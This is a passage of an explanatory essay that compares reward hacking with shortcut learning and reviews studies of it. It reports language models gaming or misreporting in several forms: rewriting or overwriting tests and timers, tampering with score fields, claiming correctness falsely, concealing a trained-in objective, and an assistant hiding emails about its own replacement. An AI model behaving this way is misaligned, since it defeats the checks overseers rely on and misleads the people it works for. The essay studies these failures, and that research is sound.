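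Yang and colleagues also trained a language model to solve maths problems against each of four reward models. The table gives averages over two standard sets of problems:

| Reward model | How often it picked the preferred answer | Correct final answers after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
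| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The clearest sign of reward hacking in the study came from InfoRM, an earlier method for filtering out irrelevant information. As training against it continued, the reward it predicted diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. Yang and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, so its exact score should be treated with some caution. InfoRM was less than two points worse than the standard reward model at picking the preferred answer, but the language model trained against it did about 20 points worse. Accuracy on existing answers therefore seems to be a poor guide to what will happen once a language model starts producing new answers that the reward model overrates.

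The standard reward model in this study also gave lower scores to longer maths solutions. Reward models often score longer answers higher, but the direction of the length bias depends on the data. A remedy that only penalises long answers would have made this reward model worse.

### One name for three failures

Yang and colleagues say that when reward models exploit spurious correlations, the behaviour is also called goal misgeneralisation or shortcut learning in traditional reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' survey lists goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming among the "synonymous or closely related" concepts people use to discuss reward hacking.

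These terms apply to different parts of the system. In the length example, the reward model learned a shortcut, possibly from correct labels. The language model did not misgeneralise its goal, because that requires correct feedback, and the reward for each padded answer was too high.

Treating the two networks as a single learner doesn't show which one needs repair, but one could use it to defend the merger. This learner takes in people's ratings and produces a trained language model, so if the ratings were right, it learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

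### Right answers by unsound reasoning

For maths and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In maths, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The working the model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, normally isn't scored.

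A model can earn full marks for a correct answer it reached by an invalid method. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out both threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong.

Sometimes the check accepts wrong answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) deliberately added programming problems whose tests were too weak to catch incorrect programs, and training converged on a worse policy. This is ordinary exploitation of a misspecified reward, since incorrect programs earned the reward. In the 16/64 example, by contrast, the check correctly accepted 1/4.

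Wang and colleagues nevertheless count cases like the fraction as reward hacking. They argue that any practical score compresses the many things people care about into one number, so very different behaviours end up with the same score. A rigorous derivation and a lucky rule of thumb with made-up working fall into one "equivalence class" if the evaluator sees only the answer. The survey sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits:

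| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Padding an answer |
| Representation | Unsound methods that score the same as sound ones | A right answer with fabricated reasoning |
| Evaluator | The weaknesses of a reward model or AI judge | Wording an answer to manipulate the judge |
| Environment | The tests, tools or records behind the score | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

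The most direct argument for classing internal shortcuts as reward hacking is at the representation level, but membership in an equivalence class isn't enough to make a shortcut a hack. Ordinary addition and adding angles on a circle also fall into one class, and adding angles isn't a hack. The survey's definition also requires training to shift the model towards outputs that score well but serve people worse.

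Unsound working can meet the second half of that requirement, because it is part of the output and people read it to learn a method or to decide whether to trust an answer. But it is less clear that training shifts the model towards unsound working if sound working earns the same reward.

### Does a tie favour the shortcut?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct final answers favours sound reasoning. They study GRPO, a popular training algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

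Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability *α*, and unsound reasoning with probability *β* (unrelated to the penalty above). If a share *p* of the answers use sound reasoning, and the rewards have standard deviation *σ*, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

unsound reasoning: −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

When *α* is greater than *β*, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. Correct answers earn the same reward whatever the reasoning behind them, but unsound reasoning leads to correct answers less often. The proof assumes large groups and a simplified form of GRPO.

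The theorem puts all unsound reasoning together, though, and some of it may work very well. Suppose a model sometimes remembers the answer to a problem and invents a derivation for it:

| How the model answers | Share of answers | Correct | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 50% | 80% | +0.50 |
| Remembers the answer and invents a derivation | 10% | 90% | +0.70 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 40% | 15% | −0.80 |

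Unsound reasoning as a whole reaches the right answer only 30% of the time, so the theorem applies and training discourages it on average. But remembering the answer has the highest advantage of the three. Training reinforces this shortcut because it is more reliable than the model's sound reasoning.

Wang and colleagues give another reason to expect shortcuts to win, which is that they take less computation. Unless developers penalize long answers, however, the reward doesn't depend on how much computation an answer took. Needing less computation can still help a shortcut if it leads the model to try the shortcut more often, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already tries. Suppose the model solves a problem by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and by a shortcut in 20%, and both always give the right answer. If training increases the two in proportion until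 they account for every answer, the shortcut ends up with about 95% and sound reasoning with about 5%. Training on that problem then stops changing the model, because when every answer in a group is right, none is better than average.

Gradient starvation had much the same effect in the two-weight model, where the cue left little error for shape to correct. A model can therefore learn a shortcut because it is easier to learn than the intended method, even when both earn the same reward. That doesn't show that the reward favors the shortcut. If this counts as reward hacking, so does what the star classifier did. Remembering answers in the last table is closer to the boat example, because the shortcut earned more reward than the intended method.

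### How often reasoning is unsound, and whether training makes it worse

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after training on final answers alone. Human readers found six kinds of unsound reasoning behind its correct answers. Some were minor, such as calculating *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asked only for the absolute value. In the kind the researchers call a miracle step, the derivation breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification.

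To test whether the model could produce these answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it answer directly and collected its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. This is consistent with the model remembering answers from its earlier training, but they acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Allowing 64 guesses also makes the correct answer more likely to appear.

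They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did in 12 of its 25. These rates aren't typical, because the researchers had chosen problems for which all the small model's correct answers came from unsound reasoning, and companies have since released much stronger models.

Mang and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking and say that final-answer training reinforces it. To reduce it, they use a reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. The model trained this way produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 from the one trained on final answers. Scoring the reasoning clearly helped, but comparing two trained models doesn't show that final-answer training made miracle steps more common than they were before training.

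Rewarding an unsound method doesn't always entrench it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on maths and tracked the problems that each initially solved in under 10% of attempts. Excluding problems that never earned a reward, the models showed no real improvement on about half. Their few correct answers to that half tended to have especially poor reasoning. In one, the model called a three-dimensional region a square but still got the right volume.

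Chen and colleagues say that the model "unintentionally 'hacks' the reward" in such cases. Yet the rewarded shortcuts didn't become dominant, since the success rate on these problems stayed below 10%, even when the researchers gave every training group the same number of correct answers. Solving these problems required parameter changes unlike those for other problems, so progress on the others didn't help. With prolonged training, success on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on separate test problems fell, which looks like memorisation.

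Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made sound reasoning more common. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after this training, and counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning and the answer were both right. The trained model was more likely to succeed at least once, whether it had one attempt or as many as 1,024.

The same kind of training can also make one model mostly stop reasoning and another reason more. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model gave no reasoning for 27.5% of 80 test questions before training and for 96.25% afterwards. A 7-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step on 40% of the questions before training and 97.5% afterwards, and the share of its solutions with errors in the derivation fell from 85% to 47.5%. One plausible explanation is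 that the smaller model's reasoning helped so rarely that dropping it did not lower its reward.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. If that holds more widely, RLVR mostly selects among methods that a model already has, and the shortcuts it amplifies come from earlier training.

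Most of these figures come from using language models to judge the reasoning. This is a weakness, because *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models routinely overlooked trivial flaws that researchers had inserted into maths solutions with correct answers. The models often worked out the answer first, then excused the flawed step. Mang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did check their judges against people, so their results are more trustworthy.

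### Loopholes in the training environment

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments by Pin-Yu Chen's team in which language models found loopholes during reinforcement learning. According to the post, this risk differs from standard reward hacking because it arises "even when reward objectives are correctly specified". The post connects the risk to shortcut learning, with an example much like the pneumonia classifier.

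The team built four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. Asking whether the intended behaviour could have earned as much shows that they are quite different:

| Game | What the models learned to do | Could the intended behaviour have earned as much? |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Answer safely or unsafely depending on the style of the prompt | Yes, if the reward judged every answer correctly |
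| Audited self-grading | Claim to be right regardless of the truth when audits were rare | Only if every answer was right |
| Proxy metric gaming | Write summaries that scored well on word overlap but were less useful | No |
| Reward tampering | Change a score field instead of solving the task | Only if the model solved every task |

The first example fits IBM's description. A model that relies on the writing style of a request instead of its content has learned an input-cue shortcut, and it could learn this even with a correct reward. In the other three, the model received a reward for a false claim, a poor summary or an altered score, so they look like standard reward hacking.

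The post recommends balanced training data without hidden correlations. That could help in the first game if harmful and harmless requests came in every style, but it would not stop a model from changing its own score if doing so still earned the reward.

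## Does reward hacking require a model that pursues its score?

"Hacking" and "gaming" normally describe things people do on purpose. If the words require a purpose, they exclude ordinary image classifiers, but they may also exclude the boat that circled the lagoon, probably the best-known example of reward hacking.

### Being optimised and optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an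 optimiser because its designer did all the searching. The paper treats image classifiers the same way, because training reduces their errors but they generally don't search for anything themselves.

A trained network can also be an optimiser, for example if it learns to predict the results of several plans and choose the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective, which may differ from the training objective. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. One agent might learn to look for doors and another to look for red things, and both would earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

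The agent that looks for red things is pursuing something, but not its score. People who ask whether a network "pursues" anything may have any of these columns in mind:

| System | Did training select it for scoring well? | Does it search for something? | Does it search for its score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Boat agent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maze agent that plans routes to red things | Yes | Yes | No |
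| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes, it looked ahead for moves likely to win |

The last column is a poor guide to which systems are reward hacking. AlphaGo pursued wins, which its training rewarded, but Move 37 wasn't a hack. The boat is the standard example of reward hacking, although nobody has shown that it pursued points.

Pursuit can also be defined so weakly that it covers everything. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as whatever its behaviour appears to optimise, and they accept that even a brick arguably has one. A bottle cap's objective is just to behave like a bottle cap. A classifier also pursues something in this sense, but saying so adds nothing to a description of what it does.

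If gaming strictly requires a model to pursue its score, an image classifier is not gaming anything, though looser definitions drop that requirement. Hubinger and colleagues' strict criterion, internal search, may not be the right one, since they say it is unclear whether such search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### What reward does to a network

It is tempting to think that reinforcement learning removes the problem, because an agent trained on reward must surely want reward. Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. In the simplest of these, each weight changes after an action by

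change in weight = learning rate × reward × slope of log(probability of that action)

where the slope measures how much the log-probability rises as the weight increases.

Suppose a toy boat has one weight, *w*. It circles the lagoon with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) and races otherwise. The weight starts at 0, so the boat circles half the time. The slope for circling is 1 minus the probability of circling, which is 0.5. If the boat circles once, earning 3 points, and the learning rate is 1, the weight rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of circling rises to 82%. After the boat circles a second time, the probability rises to 89%.

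The points were used only to decide how far the weight moved during training. The trained boat contains a weight of about 2.05 and no representation of points, so it would circle just as often if someone stopped training and switched off the scoring.

Turner describes reward as something that strengthens the computations that led to it. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but this gives it no obvious reason to press the button, because thoughts about the button didn't lead it to pick up rubbish.

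One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red objects. The star task has the same ambiguity, but between visual features instead of goals. Turner adds that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes but did not produce organisms that aim to do so.

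Turner defines a "reward optimiser" by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Such an agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly or search for it, so this definition is less demanding than Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

Others dispute how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay does discuss value iteration, which computes the long-run reward available from every situation and acts on those estimates. Under the right conditions, this provably finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs don't apply to real agents because they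 can't try everything.

Language models raise a different difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws his earlier argument that training can't strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward because the agent can't start out with any. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

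In the later essay, Turner separates reward optimisation from specification gaming and says what people have observed in language models is "basically pure specification gaming". A typical case is a model that writes the expected answers to a set of tests into its program instead of solving the problem. If Turner is right, a definition of reward hacking that required pursuit of reward would exclude the classifiers and almost everything people now call reward hacking in language models.

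The line between his categories isn't always clear. A commenter on the essay describes a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. That looks like an attack on the score itself. Another commenter replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model changed what that function measured rather than the function itself. Both descriptions fit, and we can't tell from either what the model was pursuing.

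### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during reinforcement learning, while others include cheating on an evaluation after training.

The first meaning is misspecified-reward exploitation. Nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because it also depends on the reward that trained the model and the reward its developers would have preferred. The second is task gaming, which can be visible in a single conversation.

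Exploiting a faulty reward during training and cheating on tasks often go together, but each can occur without the other. If a reward model slightly overrates answers containing the word "genuinely", the language model will learn to use the word too much. Its training exploited a faulty reward, but the model isn't cheating the user when it calls a cake recipe "genuinely delicious". Training a model on documents about reward hacking can also make it cheat on tasks, even though it was never rewarded for cheating.

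METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of leading AI models, calls all such cheating "reward hacking", though it notes that the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes their cheating as evidence that they learned in training to cheat for higher reward, and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. This is plausible for many models, but cheating on a test doesn't establish what a model learned in training.

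If training rewarded the cheating, developers trying to stop it can fix the tests that rewarded it, but even perfect tests may not remove a habit that came from somewhere else.

An ordinary shortcut fits neither meaning:

| Case | Did training score unwanted behaviour highly? | Did the model cheat on a task in its prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat in the lagoon | Yes | No, it had no prompt |
| Overusing "genuinely" | Yes | No |
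| Cheating learned from documents about cheating | No | Yes |
| Rewriting tests during training, then again afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Star classifier | No, it scored only correct labels | No, it had no prompt |

The pneumonia classifier is closer to the first meaning, because it scored better by using the hospital as a clue than by looking for disease alone. But it counts only if "reward" includes an ordinary loss, and even then its developers would have wanted each correct label to score well. They disliked the reason for the label, which the loss did not measure.

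### Cheating learned from correct solutions

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, learned to cheat from training that never rewarded cheating. The researchers used programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for finding the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might expect 20. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

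They first added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, which they checked with another language model and by hand. Then they deleted the instruction and trained the model on those solutions.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. A model trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in hacked less.

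The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding a special case for a wrong test but then wrote the correct program. With the instruction removed, the training data showed a model thinking about the tests unprompted. The final programs were all honest, but training also made that kind of reasoning more likely.

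The effect depended on how much a model already hacked. The same data made GPT-4o hack more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in.

The experiment covered only one kind of task, with 146 training solutions. The researchers hadn't trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation more directly. They also think it very unlikely that leading models cheat for this reason. Still, the result makes cheating in a test weaker evidence that the reward in training was faulty.

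It also looks a lot like shortcut learning. The feedback on the answers was correct, but the model, like the star classifier, still learned something its trainers didn't want. However, the star classifier failed only when the shapes moved, while this model hacked on the same kind of problem it had trained on. That also sets it apart from the usual cases of goal misgeneralisation. Someone could argue that the feedback was at fault, because it was based on the programs and not the reasoning.

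### Telling pursuit from habit

A model that repeats behaviour which used to score well looks the same as a model that pursues a high score, as long as that behaviour keeps scoring well. To tell them apart, researchers have to change which behaviour scores well, give the model evidence of the change, and see whether it switches to the behaviour that now scores well.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) did this with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers trained the model on made-up documents, such as blog posts and study abstracts, that presented these biases as fact. They then trained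 it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

The model also began to exploit the other five. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model's earlier training data described this preference, but its later training contained no examples of anyone acting on it.

In a second test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which announced a newly discovered bias, for instance that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code, even where the blocks serve no purpose. When they then asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model sometimes put its answer in a code block.

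The model might simply have become suggestible, so the researchers also tried articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. They subtracted the rate at which the model followed those preferences from the rate at which it followed preferences attributed to reward models. The difference was close to zero before the training on biases and rose throughout it. When they repeated the procedure without the made-up documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so the behaviour seems to have been guided by what the model had read about reward models.

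Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including new ones. They don't require the model to represent the objective internally. By that standard, this model pursued what it believed reward models favour. A model with only a habit would have kept adding chocolate to recipes and ignored the new information about code blocks.

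The researchers set out to create such a model, so the experiment can't show how often normal training produces one. It does show that the behaviour is possible, that people can test for it, and that it can be hard to spot from outside. The researchers trained the model to conceal its objective and asked four teams to work out what was odd about it. Three teams had access to its training data and found the objective, one of them within 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model and hadn't found it after more than 70 hours of combined work.

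This test doesn't apply to the star classifier, because it has no way to receive information about a change in what scores well. Only retraining can change its behaviour in response to a new score. This seems a better reason to deny that it pursues its score than the fact that it only sorts pictures.

### A direction called "shortcut"

Researchers can also look for signs of pursuit in a network's internal activity. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all its tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

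Both models tried to rewrite the tests almost immediately, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about ten training steps, they mostly went back to attempting the problems, which were too hard for them. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with a line that printed a success message.

Whether and when the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they could get honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, though Llama-3.2-3B did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. As the toy boat shows, training can produce this pattern without the model weighing its options, because training shifts probability towards whatever has been getting more reward.

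To see what was happening inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness. The sentences in a pair were alike except for the concept. They recorded the network's internal activity *h* for each sentence, as a list of numbers, and averaged the differences over 60 of the pairs:

*d* = average of (*h* with the concept − *h* without it)

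The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. To score how strongly the concept is present during a programming attempt, the researchers multiply the direction, number by number, by the activity during that attempt and add up the products. On the 20 pairs they had held back, the right sentence always scored higher with each direction.

The shortcut score rose with the rate of cheating and was clearly higher for attempts that rewrote the tests. The deception score rose only slightly. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a deliberate strategy aimed at an evaluator.

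In this experiment, "shortcut" means gaming a measure. In one of the example pairs, a speaker whose score depends on closing support tickets decides to close them without fixing anything, and the contrasting sentence says to fix the underlying problem. All the published examples of the concept are of this kind, and none resembles taking grass as a sign of a cow. The experiment therefore compared one kind of gaming with deception and did not test for the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, so it does not show that a network represents a hack as just another shortcut of that sort.

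The examples also weaken Wu and Tang's conclusion. A sentence about maximising one's score without doing the job is quite close to what people mean by pursuing a score. If this direction is active during hacking, that could as easily indicate that the model is pursuing its score as that it isn't. Alternatively, the models may connect rewriting tests with the idea of gaming a measure without using that idea to decide what to do.

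Interventions give some evidence on that last point. When the researchers removed the shortcut direction from the network's activity while it was writing programs in training, Phi-4-mini's final hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3%. Most of the hacking remained, so either it didn't depend entirely on this direction or training compensated for the removal. Reducing the reward for attempts with a high shortcut score lowered the rate more, to 24.9%. That makes the direction useful for detecting hacks, but it doesn't show that the direction causes them.

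### Models that reason about reward

These two models are tiny by current standards, and neither had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment. There is more reason to suspect that larger models trained to reason at length pursue their score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after such training. The later model in each pair gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others.

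In one of those other tasks, a customer service model had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often with angry customers than with friendly ones. Doing so would raise its average rating, but a tactful person might also avoid asking an angry customer for feedback. Another task controls better for tact. An email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing either the email assistant itself or an assistant in the messaging program Slack. Tact would not easily explain why the assistant hid the first version more often than the second, if it did.

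The study doesn't establish why training had this effect. The models may have learned specific exploits that earned reward, or a habit of reasoning at length may have made them more likely to notice and use a loophole. The study defines gaming as any unintended action that scores highly, so its results hold under either explanation.

The most direct evidence about reward comes from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts that give the model an instruction and hint that breaking it, for example by giving an odd number, would get the reward. The later checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the earlier one and the released version of o3.

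Several variations make confusion an unlikely explanation:

- The later checkpoint also followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not when the same field had a name with a negative meaning, such as "cost" or "loss".
- It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it.
- It decoded a hint written in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read, then followed it.
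- When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it broke the instruction, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

The later checkpoint often chose the supposed reward over the stated task, which is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. It also responded to new descriptions of what would score well, as did the model that added code blocks. This casts some doubt on Turner's claim that language models are not literally trying to maximise their reward, and we can no longer say without qualification that nobody has seen anything like a reward seeker.

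But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because no training reward depended on these answers. The hint was just more text in the prompt, and a model might take it as a clue to what the person wanted. Turner's later essay also lists several reasons why a model might write about getting reward. It might be using the word loosely to mean doing well, copying what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else. Turner denies only the remaining possibility, that the model values reward for its own sake.

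The post on o3 is similarly cautious, saying of the model that "we can't tell what it is". It disagrees with people who concluded from o3's reasoning that the model simply wanted reward in the current task. They found that fairly reassuring, since they thought a model with secret long-term plans would hardly give itself away in a toy test. The post argues that a model with longer-term aims could have learned that going for the reward usually works, and might correctly expect no serious consequences if somebody noticed. A commenter replies that this would still be a very bad strategy for a coherent schemer. The exchange didn't settle the question, and neither do the transcripts, because o3's reasoning includes so many possible motives that readers can find support for nearly any of them.

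Older evidence supports Turner's view. Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model in a way meant to lead it gradually towards editing its own reward function, then gave it repeated opportunities to do so. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on his essay proposes an intermediate view, which seems to fit the evidence best so far. On this view, models like o3 are disposed to "solve the task", mainly in settings such as programming, where what they treat as solving it is closer to what graders accept than to what people intend. Such a model pursues something related to its score but doesn't pursue reward for its own sake.

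If reward hacking required a model to pursue its score, we would need better tests before deciding whether o3's cheating counted. Most researchers don't wait for such tests, and there seems to be little reason to, since they can already see that the model got a better score by breaking an instruction.

### Do shortcuts and hacks have the same consequences?

A better argument for distinguishing shortcuts from hacks is that learning to hack may lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites several experiments in which reinforcing certain hacks led to worse misbehaviour. In one of them, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), models that learned to hack harmless tasks also showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model misbehave in ways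 the training never covered.

What a model learns from a hack seems to depend on how the prompt presents it. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better later, when the instruction is gone. The idea is that a model told to cheat learns less about cheating in general. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did nearly the reverse, in that the researchers removed an instruction to cheat, left in the reasoning it had produced, and got more cheating. But better behaviour in ordinary tests may be misleading, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears only when certain contexts trigger it.

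A plain shortcut may not spread in the same way. A pneumonia classifier only outputs a probability for each scan, so it has no other behaviour that could get worse. The Fudan survey describes a continuous path from simple shortcuts to broader misalignment, and this might hold for language models, which do have other behaviour. However, the spread in Marks and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on what the model had read about reward models. It had a general idea, "what reward models like", that connected chocolate in recipes to verses about poems. If hacks usually spread through an idea of this kind, then a language model that learns to treat long answers as good ones, without connecting this to cheating, has no comparable idea through which the habit could spread.

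That is a guess about the mechanism, but researchers could test it. They could train one model on answers that rely on a misleading cue and another on answers that openly exploit a grader, then compare how both behave on unrelated tasks. If only the second model behaved worse, that would be a practical reason to use different words for the two behaviors.

This does not make hacks more harmful than shortcuts in general. The boat hurt nobody, while a classifier that recognises the hospital instead of the disease could leave patients untreated. To find the harm from a shortcut, people should test the same task under other conditions, but for a hack in a language model they should also test other tasks.

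### How classification changes a measurement

Evaluators have to decide how to count a cheat, whatever they call it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 45 without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheats count as failures, 56% (45 out of 80) if evaluators discard them, and 65% if they count as successes.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In this example, the model misses the 50% mark at this task length under the first rule and meets it under the other two. The choice of rule can change the time horizon greatly when a model cheats often on long tasks. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR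 did not consider the figures robust.

Choosing among these figures requires deciding which solutions were legitimate, and people can do that without knowing what the model was pursuing. A program that passes by overwriting the timer hasn't made anything faster, whether the model planned this or did it out of habit. A remembered answer is harder to judge because it is correct and breaks no rule, but may be little evidence of whether the model could solve a similar problem it hadn't seen.
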